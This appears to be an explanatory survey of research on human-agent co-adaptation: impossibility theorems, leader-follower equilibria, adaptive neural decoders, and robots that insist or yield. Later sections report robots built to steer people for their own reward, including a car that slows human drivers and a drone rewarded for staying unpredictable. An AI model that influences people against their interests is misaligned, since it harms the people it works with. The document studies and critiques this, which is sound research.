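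The proof constructs a Bob to defeat each kind of algorithm. Suppose Alice's algorithm always eventually settles on one counter. Bob works out in advance which counter she is least likely to choose. He moves at random until she has almost certainly settled, then meets her reliably at that counter and nowhere else. With ten counters, the chance that she chose it is at most one in ten. If she settled elsewhere, she stays there, matches Bob one time in ten by luck, and never discovers the counter where he would meet her reliably.

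Now suppose Alice never stops exploring. Bob works out how long she is likely to stay at her current counter, moves at random until that time has passed, and joins her only if she is still there. She nearly always leaves before then, so she sees only random play, even though any counter would have given her a reward of 1 in the long run if she had stayed.

An algorithm could also mix the two, for example by tossing a coin at the start to decide whether it will ever settle. The first trick works well if Alice is likely to settle, and the second if she is likely to keep exploring, so whatever the odds, at least one of them leaves her with substantial regret. Loftin and Oliehoek also tried a more lenient measure, which compares Alice's earnings with what an expert could still earn after the worst possible start, and the same bound applies.

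### What the theorem means for people

In the proof, Bob knows Alice's algorithm completely and uses that knowledge to avoid agreeing with her. People who play with an agent rarely know how it learns, and they usually want to complete the shared task. The theorem shows that every algorithm has at least one bad partner, but not how common such partners are. An algorithm could fail with this Bob and still do well with nearly everyone.

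Some of these Bobs may not be possible in practice. When an algorithm might either settle or explore forever, Bob's calculation of how long to wait may never finish, in which case no computer could carry out his strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

In another respect, their standard is too lenient for a real team, because an average over infinitely many rounds ignores any finite delay. If Bob takes a thousand episodes to follow Alice to a new counter and then stays with her forever, she has no regret. But a person who plays twenty episodes with Bob in an afternoon would see him fail to follow in every one.

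An agent that drops a new approach after three episodes may have learned only that the person had not adjusted yet, even if the person was willing to adapt.

### Assumptions that make cooperation learnable

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting Bob to adaptation that makes sense given what he believes about Alice. In one version, he chooses the simplest of the strategies that do best given those beliefs. If he is sure that Alice will always play a1, he has no reason to use a grim trigger, since always playing b1 earns the same and is simpler. If he thinks she is equally likely to always play a1 or always play a2, adapting to her is worth the extra complexity.

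The other version assigns each player a level of reasoning. Level 0 players never adapt, level 1 players adapt to a level 0 partner, and each higher level best-responds to some mixture of the levels below. Capping Bob's level might exclude strategies that are not a best response to any plausible Alice. Some methods for training agents build partners level by level like this, but Loftin and Oliehoek left for future work the task of finding algorithms with guarantees under either assumption.

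In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) instead obtained guarantees by restricting memory. If players can react completely differently to every possible history, the paper's measure of regret coincides with Loftin and Oliehoek's, and in the worst case the average loss per round never shrinks to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that to avoid this, both the partner and the strategies used as the standard of comparison must have imperfect memory.

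Their guarantees assume that memories of the distant past fade exponentially. Once the last L rounds are fixed, changing anything earlier can multiply an action's probability only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is less than 1. If γ is 0.5 and the last four rounds are fixed, earlier events can change the probability by only about 3%. Under this condition, the average regret can approach zero if the standard of comparison changes slowly and the learner can solve a hard optimisation problem. If the partner's strategy also changes slowly, Liu and colleagues give an algorithm that avoids this problem.

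A strict limit on memory would not be enough, because a player can store old information in its own recent moves. The fading condition also rules out a strict copier, since any action that a player sometimes takes must always have some chance of occurring. The 2026 guarantee thus assumes both forgetting and randomness, which Foster and Young thought necessary in 1996. People's memories do fade, but perhaps not this fast, and someone may remember a single bad collision for a long time.

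### Learning from how a population cooperates

Another approach starts from the fact that people already cooperate with each other. Loftin and colleagues (2023) call a group of agents socially intelligent if its members meet two conditions. Each must be consistent, meaning it does nearly as well over a fixed number of rounds as the best response to its partner's observed behaviour. Any two members must also be compatible, meaning they do about as well together as in some equilibrium for which no other equilibrium is better for both of them.

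If both partners know the payoffs of a common-payoff game and one stays at one of the best counters, a consistent partner has to learn to meet it there within the allotted rounds. This argument doesn't apply to Bob in the impossibility theorem, because he can put off cooperating for as long as he likes.

Cooperation is harder for an agent that does not know what its partner wants. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, study finite repeated games in which each side's payoffs are private and may differ. They show that even if a population's members are consistent and compatible, this is not enough to ensure that an agent can cooperate with them at first meeting. The members may begin with a handshake, a sequence of moves from which each learns what the other wants, and play cautiously with anyone who gets it wrong.

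If the handshake takes k rounds and each player has N actions, there are N^(2k) possible openings. An agent that has seen M of them in recordings of the group fails, in their construction, with probability

(1 − 1/N^k)(1 − M/N^(2k)).

With two actions and three rounds, there are 64 openings. An agent with no recordings fails 87.5% of the time, and one that has seen half of the openings still fails about 44% of the time. In the worst case, when the agent fails, its partner loses everything it could have gained from cooperation. The conventions taught on hanab.live pose a similar problem for an outsider, although their purpose is to share information about cards, not to keep strangers out.

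Recordings help only if the group's members are both consistent and compatible. If they are consistent but not compatible, they may have settled into poor outcomes with each other, and even unlimited recordings may not show the agent how to do better. If they are compatible but inconsistent, one wrong move by the agent may provoke permanent retaliation, so it has to imitate them perfectly.

When both properties hold, the agent can imitate a member of the group for the first few rounds, until it has seen roughly how the pair shares the gains, and then commit to a strategy under which a partner who best-responds will do at least as well on average as before. The number of recordings required then depends on the length of the imitation phase. Loftin and colleagues prove a bound whose main factor is N^(2(t+1)), where N is the number of actions and t is the number of rounds imitated. With two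 actions, this factor is 4,096 for five rounds and more than four trillion for imitating all of a 20-round game. The bound assumes that members of the group already cooperate well within those first five rounds.

After the agent commits, the partner must make all further adjustments, so the plan works only if the partner learns within the session. The Hanabi players who took the same risks on Outer's hints as on more reliable ones give a reason to doubt this, though few of them played enough games to find out how unreliable Outer's hints were.

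## Does the slower partner lead and the faster one follow?

The slower partner can lead, but only if it chooses its behaviour with the faster partner's response in mind. The pair may then settle on an outcome that suits the slower partner, because the faster one keeps adjusting to whatever the slower one does.

Most of the evidence comes from games where the person and the machine have different objectives. The two cooks share one score, so how fast each one adapts has a more limited effect.

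### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Both of the cooks' conventions are Nash equilibria, in which each player's action is a best response to the other's. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to an action and the other (the follower) best-responds. The leader picks the action that gives it the best outcome after the follower responds.

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, designed a game in which these are different points. A person chooses a number h, a machine chooses a number m, and each tries to keep its own cost low:

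person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

If m stays fixed, the person's cost is lowest at h = m/3 − 2/15. If h stays fixed, the machine's cost is lowest at m = h. Both conditions hold only at h = m = −0.2, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Suppose the person leads, knowing that the machine will respond with m = h. Substituting h for m turns the person's cost into 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2, so both play 0.2. If the machine leads instead, it does best by committing to −0.08, and the person responds with −0.16.

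| | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine leads | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |

Here, leading helps the leader in both cases without hurting the follower. The machine does as well following the person as it does at the Nash equilibrium, and the person does better following the machine than at the Nash equilibrium.

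### Changing the machine's speed

Chasnov and colleagues ran three experiments online, each with a different group of 20 people. Participants moved a mouse or a finger from side to side to set h, and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed their current cost, but they couldn't see what the machine was doing. The software swapped left and right at random between trials so people couldn't memorise the best position.

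In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly taking a step that lowered its cost. Each update replaced m with m − α(m − h), so the machine closed a fraction α, the adaptation rate, of the gap to its best response. Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates: 0, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. At a rate of 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at a rate of 1 it matched the person immediately. If the machine updated 60 times a second, as often as the software recorded data, it would have closed half the gap in about four seconds at a rate of 0.003 and about a tenth of a second at 0.1.

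As the rate rose, the typical outcome moved from the Nash equilibrium to the one where the person leads. At the slowest rate, people's actions differed significantly from the person-led equilibrium but not from the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest rate, they differed significantly from the Nash equilibrium but not from the person-led one.

The bar helps explain why. Suppose both players are at 0.2. If the machine stood still, the person could cut their cost from 0.080 to 0.044 by moving to −0.067. With a slow machine, the bar shrinks when they move there and grows back only gradually. With a machine that follows immediately, the same move raises their cost to 0.108. Someone who tries small moves and keeps the ones that shrink the bar will therefore end up leading a fast machine, perhaps without realising there is another player.

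Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift would not have happened if people had also used ordinary gradient descent, treating the machine's current action as fixed. When both players do this, their resting points don't depend on their speeds.

The slow machine did not become the leader. At a rate of 0, it stayed at its Nash action, so a person who responded well would end up at the Nash equilibrium. If the experimenters had fixed its action at −0.08 instead, the person's best response would have given the machine a lower cost. At the slow rates above 0, the machine moved towards its best response to the person's current action, without allowing for how the person would react.

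Two people may find it harder to establish a leader. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) studied pairs playing movement games based on the prisoner's dilemma and on a rope-pulling contest. The pairs mostly reached Nash equilibria, whereas people who played both roles alone, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions. The paired players' similar speeds might be part of the reason, but someone playing alone also has no conflict of interest between their hands.

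People may sometimes lead on purpose. *A dynamic, embodied paradigm to investigate the role of serotonin in decision-making* (2013) describes an experiment with Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. People took longer to move when playing with an agent that learned than with agents that followed set strategies. The researchers thought people might have been trying to guide the learning agent towards stags, but they may also have taken longer because that agent was harder to predict.

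### Leading with a policy instead of an action

In their other two experiments, Chasnov and colleagues had the machine follow a policy, m = Lh, where the slope L determined how strongly it responded to the person. The machine responded to each movement immediately but changed its slope only after a pair of 20-second trials. These slow policy changes gave the person time to adapt to each slope before the next one.

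In the second experiment, the machine tried to model the person. It added a small constant to its action in one trial of each pair and measured how much the person's action shifted. It then chose the slope that would be best if the person kept responding that way. But each new slope changed how the person responded, so the machine had to measure again. It did this ten times.

In theory, the process ends with the person at about 0.28 and the machine at about 0.37. The person's cost is then 0.060, down from 0.080 when they lead a machine that simply copies them, while the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.043. In the experiment, the machine's slope shifted significantly towards the predicted value, but the shift in people's actions was not significant. The machine had a more accurate model of the person but did worse, because it did not account for how the person would adapt to its next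 policy.

The third machine had no model of the person. It tried two slightly different slopes in each pair of trials, compared its own costs, and adjusted the slope in the direction that lowered them. After ten rounds, people's actions had moved significantly towards zero, which was the machine's ideal outcome. The machine's cost was not significantly different from the lowest possible.

In theory, a slope of 5/11 is enough to hold the person at zero. Near zero, an increase in h raises the person's cost at a rate of 2/15, while an increase in m lowers it at a rate of 22/75. If m rises by 5/11 for each unit of h, the two effects cancel, since 22/75 × 5/11 = 2/15, and the person has no reason to move. The machine got close to its best outcome, but the slopes it reached still differed significantly from the predicted 5/11.

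At zero, the person's cost is 0.096, which is higher than when they lead a machine that copies them but lower than at the Nash equilibrium. The machine achieved this without learning the person's costs, which makes the method useful for an assistive device but worrying if the machine's goals conflict with the person's. A person who noticed what the machine was doing could try to influence its policy in turn, but Chasnov and colleagues saw no sign of this in sessions of 10 to 14 minutes.

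### What the person can see

The information people get about their own costs also affects the outcome. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar game with five rates: 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. In the main version, each side controlled two numbers instead of one. Thirty people saw a circle whose size showed their current cost. Another 30 saw shaded dots around the cursor, which showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the machine stayed where it was.

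With both displays, people's actions shifted from near the Nash equilibrium towards the person-led one as the machine got faster, but they generally stayed closer to the Nash equilibrium with the map. This makes sense because the map left out the machine's response. Someone who follows it to the lightest dot is best-responding to a machine they assume will stand still. With a fast machine, the dots change as soon as the person moves, and Isa and colleagues suggest people may then have paid more attention to their actual cost.

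Another possible explanation for the difference between the displays is the sampling rate. The software recorded 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the machine updated once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, the same nominal rate was two and a half times slower in real time with the map. At the intermediate rates, this alone would push outcomes towards the Nash equilibrium.

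With the circle, the machine's cost was lowest at the middle rate of 0.01, where people settled near zero. The experimenters had placed the machine's ideal outcome at zero, halfway between the two equilibria, so it benefited from any rate that left people in between. The result therefore doesn't show that medium rates are generally best for a machine.

The effect of speed appeared in both studies, but Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden co-wrote them, so the second was not an independent replication.

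### When both partners have the same payoff

These experiments gave the person and the machine different objectives, so who led affected how well each of them did. In a common-payoff game, the partners' relative speed mainly determines which convention they use.

Suppose the two cooks start at different counters. After each miss, the quick cook switches with probability 0.9 and the slow cook with probability 0.1. Let x be the probability that they end up meeting at the slow cook's original counter. In the next episode, the quick cook moves alone with probability 0.81, and they meet there. With probability 0.09 neither moves, so the chance of meeting there is still x. With probability 0.09 they swap places, and the chance becomes 1 − x because the slow cook is now at the other counter. So x = 0.81 + 0.09x + 0.09(1 − x) = 0.9. The cooks therefore meet at the slow cook's original counter 90%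 of the time, but neither is worse off for it because both counters are worth 10 points.

The partners' interests conflict once they have private burdens, such as effort. If each cook starts at the nearer counter and loses 2 points per episode for using the other one, the slow cook ends up losing an average of 0.2 points per episode and the quick cook 1.8. The team's score for passing plates is the same whichever cook switches.

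*Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) analysed a game with this structure, in which a person controls a cursor through a decoder. In the simplest version, the target is one unit away. The person produces a signal of strength E, and the decoder multiplies it by D, so the cursor moves a distance of DE. Each side minimises the shared task error, (1 − DE)², plus a penalty on its own effort, which is λE² for the person and λD² for the decoder.

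There are two equally good Nash equilibria, much like the two counters. E and D are both positive in one and both negative in the other, where the person signals in the opposite direction and the decoder reverses the signal. If λ is 0.1, both sides make the same effort at either equilibrium, but their efforts become very unequal when one side leads.

| | Person's effort (E²) | Decoder's effort (D²) | Task error |
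|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Person leads | 0.48 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| Decoder leads | 1.42 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The leader reduces its effort because the follower will make up most of the difference. The cursor falls slightly further short of the target, but the leader saves more in effort than it loses in accuracy. Madduri suggests that the partners' relative speeds could determine which of these outcomes they reach, but the thesis does not test this directly.

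### Muscle signals and a learning decoder

Madduri tested how the decoder's speed and its effort penalty affected people. The team later published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) describes the game between user and decoder as cooperative rather than competitive.

Fourteen people wore 64 electrodes on one forearm and used their muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Each completed 16 five-minute trials. Every trial started with a random decoder, which the software updated about every 18 seconds. At each update, the software calculated which decoder would have worked best on the latest data and moved the current one towards it, a quarter of the way in the slow version and three quarters in the fast one. After three updates, or about a minute, the starting decoder still had a weight of 42% in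 the slow version but less than 2% in the fast one.

People's tracking improved significantly more with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). Their estimated control strategy, meaning how their muscle activity depended on the positions and speeds of the target and cursor, also changed more during a trial. Madduri attributes this to the fast decoder changing too quickly for people to keep up. But a fast decoder also depends more on the latest 18 or so seconds of noisy muscle signals, which could make it worse even for someone who wasn't learning. The thesis also mentions this possibility.

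The study does not show that slower is always better. It had no fixed decoder for comparison, and in pilot tests a decoder that moved halfway at each update did about as well as the slow one.

Raising the effort penalty tenfold made the decoder respond less strongly to muscle signals, and people's estimated effort rose (p < 0.05). Tracking accuracy did not change significantly (p = 0.33), so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the extra work. The cursor also moved more slowly on average. Some people worked harder to maintain its speed, some accepted a slower cursor, and others did a bit of both.

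A machine could take people's effort into account if it could estimate how much that effort mattered to them. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026) studied robot assistance for wrist movements with 20 people. The robot estimated each person's cost function, including the weight they gave to effort, from how they moved. For a representative participant, the estimate settled in about 20 seconds, though that doesn't show it was accurate.

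*On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) makes a related criticism of the published version of Madduri's study. The researchers estimated each person's control strategy by fitting a linear model to about 20 seconds of data at a time. But the decoder affects which situations the person encounters, so the fitted model can change even if the person's strategy hasn't.

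For example, suppose someone's muscle activity rises in step with the cursor's error up to 2 cm and then levels off. If the errors are all 4 cm, a line through the data has a slope of 0.5. If a better decoder reduces the errors to 1 cm, the slope becomes 1, even though the person follows the same rule. The slow decoder improved tracking more, so an effect like this could account for some of the larger change in strategy that Madduri found. Waggoner also proves that a person's behaviour can change in ways that the fitted model doesn't detect.

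There is better evidence that people learned something over the whole session. They tracked the target more accurately in the second block of eight trials than in the first, although both blocks used the same set of decoder conditions. The decoder was randomly reset for every trial, so it could not have carried anything over between blocks, and the improvement must have come from the people. This doesn't show how they adapted to a particular decoder. To find that out, Waggoner suggests making small random changes to the decoder and seeing how people respond, much as Chasnov and colleagues' second machine added a constant to its action.

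## When should an agent lead a person to a new way of playing, and when should it yield?

An agent should lead if its way of playing is better by enough, and the person is likely enough to follow, to make up for the disagreements along the way. Otherwise it should yield. In practice, the agent can't see how willing a person is to change, and it may be wrong about which way is better.

### A person who may or may not follow

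Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, studied the choice between leading and yielding with a robot and a person who carry a table out of a room. The robot can face the door or away from it. Facing the door is better because it gives the robot's sensor a clear view of the exit, but the person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way. If the two turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

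The bounded-memory adaptation model describes how a person reacts to the robot. A mode is a complete way of doing the task, such as turning the table clockwise until the robot faces the door. The person assumes the robot's mode is the one it followed most often over the last k steps. If that differs from the person's own mode, the person switches to the robot's with probability *a*, called adaptability, and otherwise keeps their own. A person with an adaptability of 0 never switches, and one with an adaptability of 1 switches after a single disagreement.

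The robot has to infer adaptability from what the person does. In the experiments it considered five possible values. After each disagreement, it multiplies the probability of each value by the chance that a person with that adaptability would have acted as this one did, and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If all five values start out equally likely, a person who keeps refusing to switch changes the estimate like this:

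| Adaptability | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

The average estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and then to 0.17.

The robot can observe the table's position and both partners' recent modes, but the person's adaptability is a hidden variable that it has to estimate. It plans for the highest expected total reward, taking into account that its estimate will improve as it goes. A disagreement takes time but also shows how the person responds to one. In the table task, the robot therefore insists at first and yields once the person seems unlikely enough to switch.

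### Insist or yield over 20 steps

Suppose a task lasts 20 steps. The robot's way earns 5 points a step, the person's way earns 3, and a step on which they disagree earns nothing. If the robot yields at once, the team earns 60 points.

If the robot insists, the first step is a disagreement. The chance that the person has switched by step t is 1 − (1 − *a*)^(t − 1), and adding up the expected points over all 20 steps gives

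5 × [20 − (1 − (1 − *a*)^20)/*a*].

This is about 80 points if *a* is 0.25, but about 36 if *a* is 0.05. Insisting beats yielding when adaptability is above roughly 0.11.

Now suppose half of all people have an adaptability of 0.25 and half 0.05, and the robot can't tell them apart beforehand. It could insist for six steps and then yield to anyone who still hasn't switched. The expected scores below ignore the chance that both partners switch in the same step.

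| Robot's plan | *a* = 0.25 | *a* = 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield at once | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Insist throughout | 80 | 36 | 58 |
| Insist for six steps, then yield if necessary | 77 | 52 | 64 |

Testing the person first does better on average than either fixed plan. If the person hasn't switched by the sixth step, they have refused five times, and the chance that they are the more adaptable kind has fallen from 50% to 23%.

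The choice also depends on how many steps are left. With five left, insisting earns about 10 points even with the more adaptable person, while yielding earns 15. With 100 left, insisting earns about 401 points even with the less adaptable person, while yielding earns 300. An agent that expects a long partnership therefore has more reason to lead, and to do it early.

### Carrying the table

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested their model online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The table started at a slight angle that made the worse position look closer, and the researchers kept only people who preferred that position. One group worked with a robot that always insisted, and another with the mutually adaptive robot, which estimated how adaptable each person was. The third group did cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap roles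 so the robot can learn the person's preferences.

With the adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up doing the task the robot's way, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the insistent robot switched, because there was no other way to finish. But they rated it less trustworthy than people rated the adaptive robot (p = 0.048), and a fifth of them criticized it. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between these two groups.

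The cross-trained robot had learned to do what the person wanted, so people had little reason to change. The comparison shows that many people will switch if a robot keeps insisting on a different way for a while. It doesn't show that estimating a person's adaptability works better than a simple rule, such as insisting for three steps and then yielding.

In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set the length of the model's memory, k, to 1. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched back and forth like the two cooks who copy each other. When the person returned to their original mode, it matched what the robot had just been doing, so the robot counted the move as following and went back to insisting. With k set to 3, the robot could recognise the same move as reluctance. A much longer memory would make planning harder and the robot slower to notice a real change.

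### What yielding teaches people

In a follow-up, 43 people carried the table four times. After two rounds, the researchers reset the robot's estimate so that it would try to lead again. In the first half, 47% of people adopted the robot's way, compared with 53% in the second half, which is not a significant difference. Everyone who had switched to the robot's way stayed with it, but only 13% of those who hadn't switched did so after the reset.

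Nikolaidis and colleagues expected the holdouts to trust the robot more after it yielded, and so to become more willing to follow it. Their trust did rise, but so did their confidence that they could complete the task, since they had just succeeded by doing it their own way.

Another 58 people carried the table and then passed the robot in a hallway, where it first moved to the side they wanted. Among those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again, while only half of those who had followed the robot did so again in the hallway. People who held out gave reasons such as "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

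This could mean that some people are more stubborn than others. In a separate group of 65 people who did only the hallway task, 48% switched sides. If stubbornness were the whole explanation, people who had followed the robot with the table should have switched more often than this group, but the difference was slight. The holdouts switched much less often, at 21%, which fits the idea that the robot had taught them to wait. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it compares separate samples and behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second.

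If yielding does make people less willing to follow next time, the harm goes beyond the points lost in the current episode. In the 20-step example, a drop in adaptability from 0.25 to 0.05 would make insisting the wrong choice. The bounded-memory model leaves out this effect because it treats adaptability as fixed. *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025) instead uses a measure of stubbornness that varies over time. The robot leads until the person's preferred path conflicts with its plan and the person's stubbornness passes a threshold, and then it follows.

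### When the robot can simply ignore the person

A robot that can't move the table alone has to take a stubborn partner into account. But in shared autonomy, where a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and the robot helps, the software could ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, therefore added a penalty for each step in which the robot seemed to pursue a different goal from the person's. The robot earned 11 points for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for reaching the other. It lost 0.32 points for each step of disagreement, so the extra point for the better bottle offset about three such steps.

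In one study, 51 people chose which bottle a robot arm should pick up first, and the experimenters then defined the other bottle as better. Each person did the task three times. One robot always went for the "better" bottle, one followed the person's preference, and one used the adaptive plan.

With the adaptive robot, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's bottle in the last trial, and 12 did so at least once. With the robot that followed their preference, only 2 of 17 people ever changed bottles. The adaptive robot's average score fell between the other two and differed significantly from both.

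People trusted the adaptive robot more than the one that ignored them (p = 0.010). Their trust in it averaged 3.94 out of 5 and did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that did what they wanted, although a study with groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference. Some of the lower trust in the robot that ignored people may have come from surprise, because the researchers had warned only the other two groups that the robot had "a mind of its own".

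### Who knows which way is better?

The robot's higher score in the bottle task came from the researchers' definition of the better bottle. They meant this to represent cases in which the robot knows more than the person, for example that one bottle is too heavy to lift. But leading is justified only if the agent is right about which way is better, and neither the bottle task nor the table task tested whether the robot was right.

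If the agent is wrong about which way is better, the same plan does harm. Suppose the person's way earns 5 points a step and the robot's earns 3, but the robot believes the reverse. Yielding at once would earn 100 points over 20 steps. Insisting for six steps and then yielding would earn about 66 with the less adaptable person and 57 with the more adaptable one. The more adaptable person scores lower because they are more likely to follow the robot away from the better option.

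The plan also gives the robot no way to learn from a refusal that it might be wrong, because it counts every refusal only as evidence that the person is stubborn. People often have sensible reasons to refuse. Of those who had followed the robot's lead in the table task but refused to in the hallway, 29% explained that they were on the correct side, since "you should walk on the right hand side". The researchers had given the robot its side only to create a conflict.

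*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) partly answers this question by separating two kinds of teamwork. In some factory work, the important requirements are clear but many details are up to the worker. There the robot should act as an assistant that learns and follows the worker's preferences. When the robot has information the person lacks, it can act as an equal partner and guide them. This division is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which situation the team is in.

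In a common-payoff game, an agent could try both ways of playing and compare the scores to help decide whether to lead or yield. But the score may leave out burdens that fall on one player, such as the extra walking to a counter that earns more points.

### Failing on purpose

An agent can also lead by letting the person discover payoffs they don't know. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) model a person who chooses a best response to the robot's action, based on their own possibly wrong beliefs about the payoffs, rather than copying the robot's way. Each time the robot takes an action, the person learns the true payoffs for that action with some probability, and learns nothing about its other actions.

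The researchers tested this with a table-clearing task in which a robot picks up bottles while a person puts cups in a blue bin. The robot knocks the blue bin off the table when it reaches for a bottle, unless the person has moved the bins out of its way. It also can't lift the far bottle while there is water in it. The payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round.

| Robot's action | Person only clears the cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
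|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person sees no reason to do anything except clear the cups. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles, it will fail and the team will score 0. But the person will probably see what went wrong and prepare properly next time.

With three rounds and a 90% chance of learning each time, the model predicts a total of about 7.6 objects if the robot goes for both bottles every time, 6.8 if it always picks up only the nearest bottle, and 6 if it does nothing. Failing in the first round is therefore worth it, but it would not be if there were only one round, because there would be no later round in which to use the lesson.

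Nikolaidis and colleagues also prove that if the robot can tell whether the person has learned, it should teach early. Once the person has learned how to respond to one of the robot's actions, the best plan is to teach no new ones and to use the best action the person has learned for the rest of the interaction.

An experiment with 60 people compared this robot with one that assumed people would learn everything from seeing any one action. The second robot began with the nearest bottle, which was a less serious mistake, and tried both bottles in the second round. But seeing it knock over a bin had taught people nothing about the water bottle, and in one version of the test 6 of 10 participants left that bottle full. In that version, the robot that failed early earned 42% more over three rounds. It earned 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next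 and entered into the software whether they had learned.

The advantage would shrink in a longer series, because people eventually learn everything they need with either robot. The experimenter also told people when the robot had exceeded its motor limits, which made the lesson easier to understand. A direct request might work as well as a demonstration. In the table-carrying task, everyone switched when the robot gave spoken commands, compared with 60% without speech (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*).

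Letting the robot fail avoids part of the objection to leading, because the person sees the consequences and chooses their own response instead of giving in to a robot that won't yield. The robot still needs accurate information about the payoffs.

### Influence over many interactions

These models require a designer to list the possible modes or payoffs in advance, while other methods learn them from experience. The latter treat the partner's current strategy as a latent (hidden) variable that may change between interactions, and learn to predict the next change.

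In an example from *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), a robot and a person build towers from blocks. Suppose the person tends to reach for whichever block the robot picked up last time. If the robot has learned this, it can choose a convenient block now so that the person will choose it in the next round. Another person may react differently, so the method in *RILI* (2022) trains with a pool of partners, learns several patterns of reaction, and uses the history of play to infer which one the current partner is following.

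A person who notices how an agent is influencing them may stop reacting as it predicts. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested whether influence wears off in a driving simulation. An automated car earned more reward when it slowed the person down, for example by merging in front of them. It was programmed to expect the person to always respond in the way that was best for their own score. Each person encountered the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

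The influence wore off. The 45 online participants, who chose whether to yield or pass from a menu, passed the car significantly more often by the end. The 10 people who drove with a steering wheel also got further along the road in their last encounters than in their first. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so better driving is unlikely to explain the change. At the roundabout, online participants rarely yielded even at the start, so there was little influence to wear off.

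Sagheb and colleagues then built robots that account for how their current behaviour will change a person's later reactions. In one study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that was meant to go first. The new version of the drone earned extra reward for keeping people uncertain about its goals, and in practice it switched at random between bold and cautious behaviour. Over 25 encounters, it spent less time backing away from people than a version that always yielded at the same distance.

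In another study, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the automated car, with 30 encounters per version in each of two settings. The version that planned for long-term changes slowed people down more than the original car did. It also did better than a version that added random noise to the original car's movements, so unpredictability alone doesn't explain its success. People found it harder to predict than either of the others and felt they had to adjust to it more. The analysis counted repeated drives by the same 20 people as separate observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

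Keeping influence this way would work poorly in a cooperative game. Being unpredictable served the robot's goal in driving because it made the other driver careful, but in a shared kitchen, where each cook needs to know which counter the other will use, it would lead to mistakes such as dropped plates. Sagheb and colleagues also define influence as behaviour that changes what the person does and raises the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. In their driving studies, the person's score depended on making progress and the robot's on preventing it, so people had good reason to resist.

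Influence may last longer when the new way is good for both partners, because a person who has switched has a reason to keep playing that way. Everyone who switched to the robot's way of carrying the table kept to it in later rounds, which is consistent with this. But that was only four rounds in one session, and switching back would have meant another disagreement with the robot.

### Steering a team in Overcooked

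*Beyond Partner Diversity* (Sheng and Paleja, 2026) uses the idea of leading in the game Overcooked. The method first trains five teams of agents to play in different ways. The agents earn extra reward for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully within the next four steps. A second program then learns to recognise which of the five teams a group's recent play most resembles.

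Finally, the method trains an agent with members of these teams and rewards it when the group's play becomes more like that of a higher-scoring team. Suppose there are only two teams, with quality scores of 1 and 0.4. If the group's resemblance to the better team rises from 30% to 60%, its estimated quality rises from 0.58 to 0.76. The agent receives half of this increase, 0.09, on top of its points for cooking.

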